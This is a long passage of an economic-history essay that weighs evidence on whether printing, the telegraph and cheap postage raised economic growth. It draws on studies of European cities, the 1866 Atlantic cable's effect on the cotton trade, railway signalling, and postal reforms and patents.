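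If business skills were the reason, it should matter what a city's printers printed. Dittmar and Seabold tested this with more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600. Cities that printed more merchants' manuals grew faster, while other kinds of printing had no reliable link with growth. This could mean that printers produced manuals wherever trade was already thriving, so Dittmar and Seabold needed something that changed the supply of manuals for reasons unrelated to trade.

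Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to study the effects of competition. Almost 40% of printing cities had a single firm and nearly 20% had two, and rivals often agreed not to compete. A master printer's death broke up these arrangements and made room for newcomers. Dittmar's earlier paper, *New Media, Competition and Growth* (2015), had found that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner died, but the city's total output rose as other firms entered the market. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities grew more after the deaths of printers who produced merchants' manuals, but not after the deaths of other printers. In German cities, people who were in their late teens or early adulthood at the time of such a death were also more likely to achieve distinction in business and the professions, judging by entries in a national biographical dictionary.

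This makes Dittmar's account of the ports more convincing but narrows the claim, because the useful spillovers seem to have come from a small part of what printers sold. A city could have a press for decades without getting many of them. The technology was the same everywhere, but how much a city gained from it depended on competition.

### Where the migrants came from

Clark estimated the productivity of a whole economy, while Dittmar estimated how much some cities grew compared with others, so Dittmar's results do not refute Clark's. Dittmar also calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of all European city growth in the sixteenth century. This calculation assumes that the presses did not slow the growth of cities without them, but they may have done so by drawing migrants away from those cities.

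Printing cities could have grown faster by drawing people from other cities, without any increase in the total urban population. In 1500 the cities with presses in Dittmar's simple comparison had about 3.2 million inhabitants, and those without had about 2.3 million. If 250,000 people had moved from the second group to the first, the printing cities would have grown by 8% and the others would have shrunk by 11%. Comparing the two groups would then show a 21% advantage for the printing cities, the same as Dittmar's adjusted estimate. Trade can also shift between ports, since a merchant who calculates better than a rival elsewhere may win the rival's customers.

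Dittmar offers evidence that other cities did not lose people to printing cities, and on average they grew during the century. On the 21% estimate, printing cities had about 700,000 more people in 1600 than they would have had without presses, and on the 78% estimate about 1.8 million more. If all these extra people came from the countryside rather than from other cities, each produced 50% more in the city than on the land, and the cities in the comparison held a tenth of the region's population, the move would have raised total output by about 0.6% on the lower estimate and 1.7% on the higher one. If presses also made everyone in a printing city 10% more productive, total output would have risen by roughly another 1%.

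The total is 1.7% to 2.7% over a century, or less than 0.03 percentage points a year. That is six to ten times the direct saving in Clark's arithmetic, so Dittmar could be right that the spillovers mattered much more than the books themselves. It is also far too small to detect in estimates of sixteenth-century national output. And because cities were so unhealthy, some of the gain would have been lost when migrants died there.

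Both results can be true because printing cities were a small part of a mostly rural economy. This calculation leaves out any benefit from ideas that spread from the presses to every town and village equally, since Dittmar's comparison measures only the advantage printing cities had over other places. Clark's figures for the whole English economy would include that benefit, and they show almost no growth in efficiency before 1800.

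## Printing, science and the Industrial Revolution

Clark and Dittmar mostly looked for gains from printing in the first century or so after Gutenberg. Other historians place its main effect much later and trace it through science. In their account, cheap books let scholars compare and correct their sources, which helped them build better theories. Scientific knowledge, and the habits of measurement and experiment that came with it, then reached craftsmen and engineers, who invented the machines of the Industrial Revolution. If this is right, printing did raise the growth rate, but only after a lag of 150 to 350 years.

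### How printing helped scholars find mistakes

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein did the most to work out the early part of this chain. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), she points out that printing spread copies of the same text across Europe and also brought many different texts together in one scholar's study. Scholars no longer had to travel between libraries or spend their lives commenting on a single work. They could compare several authorities at one desk and see where they disagreed.

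Errors also became easier to correct. Copies of a printed edition shared most of their mistakes, so an author could publish one list of corrections for hundreds of readers. One list could not serve all the owners of a manuscript book, because scribes made different mistakes in every copy. But printing could also repeat a single error in more copies than a scribe could make. In 1631 English printers had to pay a fine for Bibles that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery.

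Printers also spread bad information. They issued ancient and medieval maps when sailors had more accurate hand-drawn charts that few other people saw. A collection of mystical writings, which scholars wrongly attributed to an Egyptian sage, went through 15 editions before 1500. Eisenstein thinks even the bad maps helped, because readers who had several conflicting maps tried to work out which was right.

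Astronomy shows how this could lead to discoveries, and how long it could take. The Alfonsine Tables, thirteenth-century planetary predictions based on the theory of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, first appeared in print in 1483. Copernicus bought the 1492 edition, and *Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* credits printed sources with making much of his life's work possible. Rival tables based on Copernicus's theory followed in 1551. In 1564, according to Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe first recorded a comparison of both sets of predictions with his own observations.

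Predictions for Mars could be about 5 degrees off under either system, ten times the width of the full moon. Tycho spent decades making better observations, and Johannes Kepler used them for new tables, which came out in 1627. That was 144 years after the Alfonsine Tables were first printed. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* puts the new tables' predictions at around thirty times better than earlier ones. Printing let an astronomer discover that both available systems were wrong, but correcting them took new observations and a new theory. Tycho even sent his star catalogue to possible patrons in manuscript.

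Eisenstein's later book, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), rests much of the argument on what she called typographical fixity, the power of print to preserve a text unchanged. She calls this fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" in a passage quoted on the blog A Working Library. The historian Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* that printed books were no more uniform or reliable than manuscripts, and Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis.

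Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in 2002. According to Williams's *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (2004), Eisenstein complained that Johns conflated the first printing shops with the industrial presses of four centuries later. Johns agreed that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history. But he held that a press preserves knowledge only if people use it in particular ways, citing Tycho's struggles to control his own printed works. This matters for growth because if reliable texts depended on the customs of authors and booksellers, a country could have many presses and get little science from them.

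### The pay of professors

In *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) used 8,357 yearly salary records from seven Italian universities to test whether printing increased the demand for science. The median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing, and came to earn twice as much after presses spread through Italy in the 1470s. The pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers hardly changed. In a summary for LSE, Dittmar and Seabold compare the size of this shift with the later fall in American professors' relative pay, when an associate professor's salary went from three times a worker's wage in 1908 to 1.6 times in 1960.

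Professors of anatomy, astronomy, botany, mathematics and natural philosophy got the largest pay rises, and pay rose most for those who published scientific work. Science's share of university courses was stable or falling before printing and rose afterwards. In Germany, where salary records from before printing do not survive, graduates became more likely to follow scientific careers.

The Renaissance alone does not seem to explain the shift towards science. Its fashionable subjects were classical literature and rhetoric, and the relative pay of teachers in those subjects was rising before printing. The trend turned towards science only after the presses arrived. This happened before the Reformation and before Europeans reached the Americas, so neither can have started it.

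The design is weak because it has no good comparison group. Dittmar notes that science grew mainly in cities that were always going to get a press in the fifteenth century, so his other method, which uses distance from Mainz, does not work here. Anything else that changed in Italian universities in the 1470s could have produced the same pattern. Salaries also measure how much universities wanted scientists, not what the scientists discovered. Dittmar's counts of scientists and inventions by city help with this second problem, because they show that university cities became centres of both after printing, including among people who were not professors.

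### From scholars to workshops

The chain from printing to industry also needs a link between science and production, because well-paid astronomy professors did not build spinning machines. Mokyr finds this link in useful knowledge, in which scientific explanations and practical recipes improve each other. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors usually had only the recipes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Ekonomipriset 2025* (2025), they therefore tried to improve things haphazardly, and some wasted years on perpetual motion machines or on making gold. Inventors who understand why something works can also rule out ideas that won't. Mokyr calls the eighteenth-century effort to bring such knowledge into production the Industrial Enlightenment.

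Printing could have carried this knowledge to people who had never studied at a university. Dittmar finds that the share of scientific books in everyday languages rather than Latin rose from 1% to 60% between the 1460s and the early 1600s, while book prices kept falling.

Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, tested whether such books affected growth, using library records of 5.5 million books printed in ten countries between 1450 and 1800. He compared each city with itself over time, so lasting advantages such as a good harbour could not explain the result, and he controlled for events that affected a whole country. When a city printed more books, its population tended to grow faster afterwards. Books on technology and finance had the strongest links with growth, and books on medicine and history also had reliable ones. Religion and literature, which made up most of the output, did not.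 Science as a whole had no clear link, but chemistry and geology, which both mattered to early industry, did.

These results fit Mokyr's account well, but they are least informative about England, where the Industrial Revolution began. The link between books and growth held in the other countries but not in England, where London dominated publishing so heavily that there was little to compare. Only 12% of the records give a subject, and books on technology became common only in the eighteenth century. Towns where industry was about to expand may also have wanted more technical manuals, and comparing each city with itself over time does not rule that out.

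Queiró also reports a study of France by Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2014), who counted subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century reference work that described trades and machines as well as philosophy. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, but not before. If subscribers had lived in cities that always prospered, those cities should have grown faster before 1750 too. An educated elite probably helped a city grow once there were industrial techniques to adopt, but did little for its growth until then.

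### Clark's case against Mokyr

Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, doubts that science and the Enlightenment contributed much to the Industrial Revolution. Textiles accounted for at least half of English productivity growth in the period, and the main textile inventors were craftsmen with little formal education and few links to the Enlightenment. The Enlightenment was also Europe-wide, yet output per person in northern Italy, home of the electrical pioneers Galvani and Volta, fell by 0.12% a year between 1760 and 1855.

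Clark also doubts that the growth in technical publishing explains the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr had noted that the number of British books on medicine, science and technology rose by 285% between the first two decades of the eighteenth century and the last two, but literary works rose by 255% over the same period. "Was the Industrial Revolution the product of the invention of the novel?" Clark asks. Queiró's results partly answer this objection, since city growth was linked to technical books but not to literature. However, Queiró's evidence for England is weak, which limits how much the results help in the English case.

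Mokyr's later work concedes much about the importance of craftsmen and makes it part of the theory. *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation* argues that no number of inventors could have produced an Industrial Revolution without skilled artisans to read their designs, choose the materials and keep the machines running. European artisans had been improving for centuries. The real price of English watches fell by an average of 1.3% a year between 1685 and 1810, or by about 80% in total, as watchmakers divided up the work and learned from experience. *Bottom-up or top-down?* also limits Mokyr's claim to a small group of the best scientists, engineers, mechanics, physicians and artisans, so it hardly matters to the argument if most workers never read a scientific book.

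This is a fair reply to Clark, but it weakens the case for printing. Mokyr says that practically every artisan learned through apprenticeship, and that their skills had little to do with schooling or literacy. If watchmakers mainly taught other watchmakers, the decisive improvement in craft skill could have happened with very few books. Printing would then matter more for people who moved between science and the crafts, such as John Desaguliers, a follower of Newton who designed water wheels and improved steam engines. Historians have plenty of examples like him, but nobody has yet shown how much of the growth in productivity depended on such people.

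### When English productivity began to grow

Any claim that printing eventually raised the growth rate needs a date for the rise. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated one for England from wages and population. Land was more or less fixed, so when the population grew, each worker had less of it and wages fell. When plague killed many workers, wages rose. Neither change is evidence of a change in productivity. But if wages are higher than expected for the size of the population, productivity has probably risen.

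The simplest version of their model is

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log labour.

They obtained the 0.70 by comparing wages and population before and after the Black Death of 1348, assuming that the deaths caused the change in wages. At that value, halving the labour force raises wages by about 62% with no change in productivity. Any rise beyond that counts as productivity growth.

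Between 1300 and 1450 England's population halved and wages rose substantially. By 1600 most people's wages had fallen again as the population recovered. In 1630 the country had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed in between. Over the rest of the 17th century wages and population rose together, which had not happened before.

Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, at which productivity would double in roughly 350 and 140 years. The table shows how the estimates of growth per decade change with the assumptions.

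| Version of the model | From 1600 to the early 1800s | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 3% | 16% |
| Main estimate: land also becomes less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |
| Main estimate, with changes in days worked per year | 3% | 6% |

All versions of the estimate favour a start around 1600. The size of the later acceleration depends much more on the model, mainly because of coal. Before steam power, nearly all energy came from food, fodder and firewood, which took land to grow. By 1850 England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy as in 1700, and almost all the increase came from coal. The main estimate treats this reduced dependence on land as a change in the structure of the economy, while the simpler versions count it as productivity growth.

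The dates are also uncertain. The simplest version gives a 27% chance that growth began in 1680 or later. The researchers searched for the starting date only between 1550 and 1800 and fixed the second break at 1810 in advance.

Clark's own productivity estimates, by contrast, fall between 1450 and 1600, and by the mid-nineteenth century they are no higher than in the fifteenth. He averages changes in real wages, land rents and the return on capital, reasoning that workers and owners can all earn more only if the economy gets more from its inputs. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of about 22% in the 1540s. Clark later corrected the error, but a large gap between the two sets of estimates remains. Clark has also said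 that the swings in his series are "quite inexplicable" unless they come from faulty measurement. Robert Allen separately estimates that farming productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850, which makes it hard to believe that there was no net gain in the economy as a whole.

By contrast, Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors (2015) found slow but steady growth in British output per person from 1270 onwards, as Bouscasse and colleagues report. If that growth came from better techniques, printing cannot have started it. But output per person can also rise because plague leaves the survivors with more land, or because people work more days in the year. Other researchers who used Broadberry's data to estimate output per worker in farming, industry and services also found that it began to rise around 1600.

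If growth began in 1600, the lag after Gutenberg was 150 years rather than three centuries, which strengthens the case that printing contributed. The gains from printing cities were far too small to account for growth of 0.2% a year, so printing could also have had benefits that reached the whole country equally.

Printing can hardly have started the growth around 1600 through science. Kepler's tables appeared in 1627, the English and French scientific academies were founded in the 1660s, and the boom in technical books came after 1700. Science could have contributed to the faster growth after 1810. If printing started the earlier growth, it probably did so through literacy, bookkeeping and the law. Bouscasse and colleagues mention printing as a possible cause, along with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, farmers' stronger rights to their land, and foreign trade. Their estimates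 help to date the change but are not evidence for printing over any of the others.

### China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire

China began printing books on a large scale in the tenth century, and much of this printing took place under the Song dynasty (960–1279). The Industrial Revolution began eight centuries later, in Britain. If printing eventually leads to sustained growth, countries that printed early should have had a head start. Song China was unusually prosperous, but historians count it among the "efflorescences", long periods of growth that later faded. They also count ancient Greece, Rome and the early Islamic world, none of which had printed books in any number.

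A 1979 review of Eisenstein's book in The New York Review of Books defends her argument by suggesting that only an alphabet made it quick and cheap to print many different texts. Chinese printers had movable type from the eleventh century but made little use of it, because they needed thousands of different characters. They mostly used carved wooden blocks, which were slow and expensive to make. The explanation is plausible, but carved blocks could still print a great many copies of one book, so China had some of the advantages Eisenstein describes.

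Korea is a problem for the alphabet explanation. Koreans printed with metal type before Gutenberg, and the oldest surviving book printed this way dates from 1377. King Sejong introduced an alphabet in the 1440s, so Korea had both at about the time Gutenberg set up his press. But the government did most of the printing from type, usually in small editions, and scholars went on writing in Chinese characters. The technology alone was not enough, because Korea lacked a market in which many private printers competed for readers. This agrees with Dittmar and Seabold's finding that a European city's gains depended on competition between its printers.

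The Ottoman Empire seems to fit the theory better. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from 1493, but the first press to print Turkish books in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s, and the empire did not industrialise early. However, it differed from England in so many other ways that its late adoption of printing proves little. Low demand for books may have delayed the presses, in which case late printing was partly a result of whatever else held back learning and trade.

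Italy is a better comparison, because it had the same alphabet and presses as England. Presses were far more common in Italy by 1500, yet Italy stagnated while England grew. A defender of printing can answer that later presses mattered more. Queiró finds that England and the Netherlands led the ten countries in book production by the seventeenth century, when both economies were doing well. But rich countries buy more books, so growth could just as easily have caused this lead.

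### What a lag of centuries does to the claim

Clark thinks that a gap of 100 to 130 years between the early Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution is too long for the first to have caused the second. Printing came even earlier, so by that standard it could not have caused the Industrial Revolution either. But the rule seems too strict, because a long lag is believable when there is a record of what happened during it. Astronomers took longer than that to get from the first printed tables to Kepler's, and historians can trace nearly every step.

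The thesis's main weakness is that it does not specify the length of the lag. It is consistent with growth that began in 1600, 1760 or 1810, so it gains little support from any of these dates. A lag of centuries also leaves time for many other possible causes. Between Gutenberg and 1600, England broke with the Catholic Church, the Crown seized and sold the monasteries' land, and transatlantic trade began. London's population grew from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The first Industrial Revolution happened only once, and a single case is not enough to separate the effects of printing from those of these other changes.

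Printing may have been necessary for later growth without being the cause of the change in the growth rate. Perhaps nobody could have built modern science on manuscripts alone, but printing had been available for a long time when growth began, so something else must explain why it began then. The argument that printing deserves credit for all later growth, because none would have happened without it, could also be made for writing or the alphabet.

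The individual links are easier to test than the overall thesis because they concern particular people and decades. The evidence is fairly good for printing's effect on scholarship and university science, weaker for technical books and city growth, and weakest for textiles, the industry that mattered most. A study of what the inventors of textile machinery had read, and who had taught them, would test the theory better than another estimate of national productivity.

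## The telegraph

Printed books were cheap to copy but travelled only as fast as a cart or a ship. The electric telegraph sent short, expensive messages almost instantly, so it mainly served people who could lose money by waiting a day. Economists can measure its effects more directly than those of writing or printing because they often know the exact day a line opened and can use the prices and shipments that newspapers printed before and after that date.

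### From signal towers to wires

For most of history, a detailed message went over land no faster than the fastest horse. France broke this limit in the 1790s with Claude Chappe's chain of towers, where operators set movable arms and read the next tower's signals through telescopes. Alexander Field writes in *Communications*, an essay for *Historical Statistics of the United States*, that a message could get from Paris to Marseille in about an hour and a half. But fog stopped the system, and it never worked properly at night. Samuel Morse's telegraph sent pulses of current along a wire, so it also worked in fog and at night. Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844.

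On land, better transport had already removed most of the delay in sending messages. The journey from New York to Chicago took six weeks in 1800, three weeks in 1830 and two days in 1860, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. The telegraph could save only the remaining two days. It made a much bigger difference across the Atlantic, where steamships still took more than a week.

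In 1850 a ten-word telegram from New York to Chicago cost $1.55, when a labourer might earn a dollar a day. A letter cost 3 cents from 1851. Western Union had a near-monopoly on telegrams, and its average price per message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to about 30 cents at the end of the century. Its customers sent 63 million messages in 1900, fewer than one for each American. Field notes that households used the telegraph much less in the United States than in Europe, so its effect on the American economy came mostly through business.

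### Cotton prices in New York and Liverpool

On 28 July 1866, after nearly ten years of failed attempts, the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic began to carry messages. News that had taken 7 to 15 days by steamship now took about one day. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, studied the effect on the cotton trade, the most important trade between the United States and Britain. She collected daily newspaper reports from the year before the cable and the year after, covering prices for the same grade of cotton in New York and Liverpool, shipments, freight costs and the age of the latest news from across the Atlantic.

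Merchants who bought cotton in New York to ship to Liverpool had to guess what it would sell for when it arrived. On 30 September 1865, for example, demand from British mills pushed the Liverpool price up by 12% within two days. A ship that reached New York on 2 October carried prices from 23 September. News of the increase arrived only on 9 October, when the New York price jumped and merchants shipped unusually large quantities. In the meantime, British mills were short of cotton even though it was for sale in New York.

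| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Liverpool news in New York, working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound of cotton | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool, bales per working day | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35%, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. Exports rose by 37% on average. Their variance rose by 114%, because merchants could now adjust cotton shipments to demand in Liverpool.

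A comparison of two years could pick up the effects of something other than the cable, especially so soon after the American Civil War. But nobody could have planned business around the date of the cable, because its success depended on weather and luck. Steinwender also used smaller delays within each year, caused by storms that held up steamships before the cable and breakdowns that interrupted the telegraph after it. The price gap tended to swing more when news was older, though this link is less certain within each year alone. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price brought by the latest ship and did not respond to Liverpool's price from the previous day, which nobody in New York could know. This makes it hard to argue that a general trend moved both markets.

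The rise in average exports is harder to explain. In Steinwender's simulations, better information alone raises exports by at most about 4%. The simulations come close to the actual rise of 37% only if merchants had also been demanding extra profit for the risk of trading on old news. That is plausible, since merchants at the time praised the cable for reducing risk, but the evidence for the cable's effect on prices is stronger.

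### How much the cable was worth

To value the gain, Steinwender began with the cotton that merchants should have shipped and did not. Suppose cotton costs 12 pence a pound in New York and 1 penny to ship, and sells for 15 pence when it arrives. Another pound would have been worth 2 pence more to a British mill than it cost to supply. Each further shipment would have raised the New York price and lowered the Liverpool price until the 2 pence had disappeared. The total loss is the area of a triangle, with the price gap as its height and the missing cotton as its base. The missing cotton is itself proportional to the gap, so the loss depends on the gap squared:

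loss = (Liverpool price on arrival − New York price at shipment − transport cost)² ÷ 2(b + c).

Here b is how much the Liverpool price falls when merchants sell one more unit there, and c is how much the New York price rises when they buy one more. Such numbers are usually hard to estimate because prices and quantities affect each other. Cotton arriving in Liverpool had left New York many days earlier, so its quantity could not respond to that day's price, and Steinwender used this delay to estimate b. For c, she used news from Liverpool, which changed how much merchants wanted to buy for reasons unrelated to American supply.

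The estimated loss fell from about £838,000 a year to £109,000. The reduction is roughly 8% of the value of American cotton exports, with a margin of error from 4% to 13%. About three-quarters of the reduction came from smaller swings in the price gap, because cotton was sent in the right weeks, and the rest came from sending more of it. Swings increase the loss because it depends on the square of the gap, so mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out. If the gap is 1 penny in each of two weeks, the squares add up to 2. If it is 3 pence in one week and minus 1 in the next, the average is the same, but the squares add up to 10.

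An 8% gain is large for one trade, but this one was small relative to the whole economy. Steinwender estimates that it equalled about 3% of all American exports, assuming that other cotton ports gained as much as New York and other goods gained nothing. If exports were a tenth of American output, which is a generous assumption, the gain was 3% × 10%, or 0.3% of output. *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866* (Fessenden 2018) puts cotton at almost 60% of exports in 1860, which would make the gain 8% × 60% × 10%, or about 0.5%. Steinwender also told Fessenden that, very roughly, a quarter of the gain may have gone to Britain. Even without subtracting that quarter, the gain equalled two or three months of growth at 2% a year. The cable raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because the delay could fall from ten days to one only once.

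The estimate leaves out some later benefits. Liverpool's merchants eventually held about half as much cotton relative to the volume of trade, and from the late 1860s traders began to sell cotton for future delivery, which let them hedge against price changes. Juhász and Steinwender (2018), in *Spinning the Web*, also found that telegraph connections increased trade in yarn and plain cloth more than trade in finished goods. Buyers could describe yarn and plain cloth in a short message, but they needed to see samples of more complicated fabrics. The telegraph also seems to have helped textile technology spread between countries, which could matter more for growth than well-timed cotton shipments.

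### Railways with a single track

The best-documented saving within the United States was in railway track. Most American lines had a single track for both directions, and before 1851 managers kept trains apart with timetables and waiting periods. A late train could meet another head-on, so managers had to allow plenty of time between trains. With the telegraph, they knew which trains were on the line and could hold one at a station until another had passed, so the same track could safely carry more trains.

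Without the telegraph, railways could have laid a second track, which Nonnenmacher reports would have cost an estimated $957 million nationwide in 1893. *Communication and Electric Utilities* (Gallman and Rhode, 2020) puts the cost of all American telegraph lines and equipment in 1890 at about $63 million, before allowing for wear. On these figures, the telegraph saved the railways about 15 times its own cost.

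Fessenden gives Field's estimate of the railway gain as about 7% of GDP by 1890. This probably compares the whole cost of the second track with one year's output, which would put American output at about $13.7 billion. If so, the annual gain was much smaller than 7%, because it consisted only of the interest and upkeep that railways avoided. If these came to 8% of the cost of the track, the saving was about $77 million a year, or nearly 0.6% of output. It was probably less, since railways would be unlikely to have built a second track on lines with few trains.

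Other firms saved capital too. Field (1987), in *Modern Business Enterprise as a Capital-Saving Innovation*, argues that railways and the telegraph made it worthwhile to hire more managers, who could speed up production and the sale of stock. A wholesaler who sells $100,000 of goods a year and replaces the stock four times needs to hold $25,000 of goods. If faster orders and deliveries let the wholesaler replace it eight times, $12,500 is enough. Meatpackers had even more reason to control their shipments closely. After refrigerated railway cars arrived in 1874, they could slaughter cattle in Chicago and send the beef east for half the cost of sending live animals, but only if they knew where the meat was going and when. Nobody seems to have added up these savings for the whole economy, so the railway figure leaves out an unknown and perhaps large part of the total.

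### Faster news for traders and shipowners

The value of faster price news is harder to judge. In 1846 a change in the New York price of wheat or corn took four days to show up in Buffalo. Two years later a telegraph line connected the cities, and their prices moved together. A Buffalo trader who heard first about a rise in New York could make a good profit by buying from someone who had not, but much of that profit was the seller's loss. Nonnenmacher points out that people might spend a great deal to be first with news that leaves nobody better off once everyone has it.

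Field (1992), in *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management of Capital*, therefore thought it unclear how much faster price data contributed to growth, and was more confident about the savings in capital. Steinwender's later study partly resolves this doubt by showing that merchants adjusted their cotton shipments in response to the news, though it does not show that every market benefited in the same way. Cotton took many days to cross an ocean, so a wrong guess was expensive to correct, while shares could change hands without being shipped.

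Fessenden reports that the economist Christopher Hoag studied shares in the New York and Erie Railroad, which traded on both sides of the Atlantic, and found that the price difference fell from 5–10% before the cable to 2–3% after it. Within the United States, the telegraph helped to concentrate trading in New York, where sellers could find buyers more easily, and this may have encouraged people to invest. But Field (1998), in *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade*, points out that trading grew so much as it became cheaper that stock exchanges and brokers used more labour and capital over time. He thinks this use of the telegraph probably benefited society much less than its use in controlling trains and stocks of goods.

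Shipping looks more like the railway case. Many cargo ships had no fixed route and went wherever there was freight. With the telegraph, an owner could learn which port had cargo and send a ship there instead of letting it sail half empty or wait. As Steinwender reports, Byron Lew and Bruce Cater (2006) argue that this lowered transport costs and increased world trade between 1870 and 1910. They allowed for several other influences on trade, but busier ports also had more reason to get a cable, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra trade the telegraph caused.

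### Telegraphs, railways and nineteenth-century growth

Unlike printing, the telegraph arrived while growth was speeding up. In Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimate, English productivity growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 0.5% after 1810. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870, but Roodman's average since 1820 is 1.7%, so growth must have been slower between 1820 and 1870.

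The English acceleration began three decades before the first commercial telegraphs, so the telegraph cannot have caused it. It could have helped to sustain that acceleration and to speed up American growth later in the century. But railways and steamships spread over the same decades, and telegraph companies often put up their poles beside railway tracks. A town could get the telegraph and the railway at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one helped it grow.

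Railways may have had a very large effect. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) compared American counties whose access to markets improved by different amounts as the network grew, and found much larger gains in national productivity than earlier research had. An earlier version of the study, cited in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020), estimated that GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways, which means that railways raised output by about a third. Some of that gain was probably due to the telegraph, since the railways in the study used it.

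There may be no correct way to divide the credit between railways and the telegraph. In an invented example, railways alone would have raised output by 25% and the telegraph alone by 1%, but the two together raised it by 33%. The remaining 7 points exist only because the country had both, so the telegraph adds 8 points if the country has railways and 1 point if it doesn't. Better data would not settle how to divide those 7 points.

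The gains from the telegraph that economists can measure separately are small. They total about 1% of output, with at most 0.5% from the Atlantic cotton trade and nearly 0.6% from single-track railways. By comparison, an economy whose income per person grew by 1.5% a year would have become about 80% richer over the 40 years to 1890. If the telegraph's other benefits made its total effect ten times as large, it would have added nearly 0.25 percentage points a year to growth over the same period. The evidence does not rule out an effect of that size, which would be a respectable share of the period's growth.

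The method Clark used for printing gives a much smaller number. At about 35 cents a message, Western Union's customers spent roughly $20 million in 1890, or 0.15% of the output implied by Field's estimate. After adjusting for deflation, message prices fell by 2–3% a year between 1867 and 1898. The direct saving was therefore 0.15% × 2.5%, or about 0.004 percentage points a year, much the same as for printing. As with merchants' manuals, the price of a telegram is a poor guide to its value, because a 35-cent message could prevent a train collision.

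The telegraph's later history is easier to interpret because the railways were no longer new. Americans sent more than twice as many telegrams in 1930 as in 1900, and the telephone was spreading too, yet income per person stayed close to its trend of 2% annual growth. If cheap, fast messages could raise the growth rate without a new railway network alongside them, growth should have sped up in these decades.

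## Cheap post, public libraries and the rate of invention

The telegraph's measurable gains came from running trains and shipping cotton with better information. Cheap information might do much more for growth if it also helps people invent things, because an invention can raise output wherever people use it. Data on prices and shipments can't show whether this happens, so some economists have counted patents and scientific citations instead. They look for natural experiments, events that gave some people better access to letters, books or journals than others for reasons largely unrelated to how inventive they already were.

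Neither measure is ideal. Many inventions never get a patent, and one patent may be worth a thousand others. A citation shows that one scientist knew of another's work, but not that anything useful came of it.

### Letters and post offices

Before 1840, British postage depended on the distance and the number of sheets, and the recipient usually paid. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or 10–20% of a professor's daily pay. In January 1840 the Post Office began carrying any letter of up to half an ounce anywhere in the country for a penny, and the price of the three-sheet letter fell to 2 pence. The British posted 73 million letters in 1839, 151 million in 1840 and 312 million in 1850.

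Scientists benefited from cheap post. John Henslow, a friend and mentor of Charles Darwin, wanted Suffolk farmers to carry out experiments together, and sent out 100 copies of printed instructions. He told Rowland Hill, the leading advocate of the penny post, that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without it.

In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022) used the fact that the reform cut postage prices most between distant towns. They took 389 articles by British authors in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the country's leading scientific journal, from the ten years on either side of the reform, and worked out where the authors and the living scientists they cited were based. Before 1840, scientists cited each other much less if postage between their towns was expensive. After the reform, about 70% of this difference disappeared. The result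 holds when the researchers compare each pair of towns with itself over time and allow for changes in how much each town published. However, the main estimates don't adjust for new railways, which also cut travel times between some distant towns in the 1840s.

Hanlon and colleagues also counted patents in English and Welsh towns and estimated how much the reform had improved each town's access to possible correspondents elsewhere. They estimated that a town whose access improved by one standard deviation more than another's, a fairly typical difference between towns, went on to produce 2.2–3.3% more patents.

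That figure may be too low, because it depends on reading the estimates, 0.075 and 0.114, as fractions of a patent per town. They come from a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which such numbers normally measure proportional changes. That would make the gain about 8–12%. The evidence is weak on either reading, because both estimates pass only a lenient statistical test and other versions of the model give results up to four times as large. The comparison also leaves out London, which produced far more patents than any other place.

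In the United States, the main change was the spread of post offices into new areas. Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016), in *State Capacity and American Technology*, followed 935 counties from 1837 to 1899. When a county with no post office and no patents got its first office, it eventually produced 0.18 more patents a year. The estimate fell to 0.05 when they allowed counties with different levels of slavery, literacy, farm wealth and manufacturing to follow different trends. An average county had about 20 post offices and 6 patents, and one more office added about 0.08 patents, or just over 1%.

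Most of the effect took up to about two decades to appear. Post offices that opened later did not predict earlier patents, so it seems unlikely that the government was simply opening offices where people were already inventing. But inventors could also post their patent applications free of charge, so some of the extra patents may have been for things they would have invented anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues treat post offices mainly as a sign that the government was present, along with its legal services and protection of property, and don't claim to have proved that the offices caused the patents.

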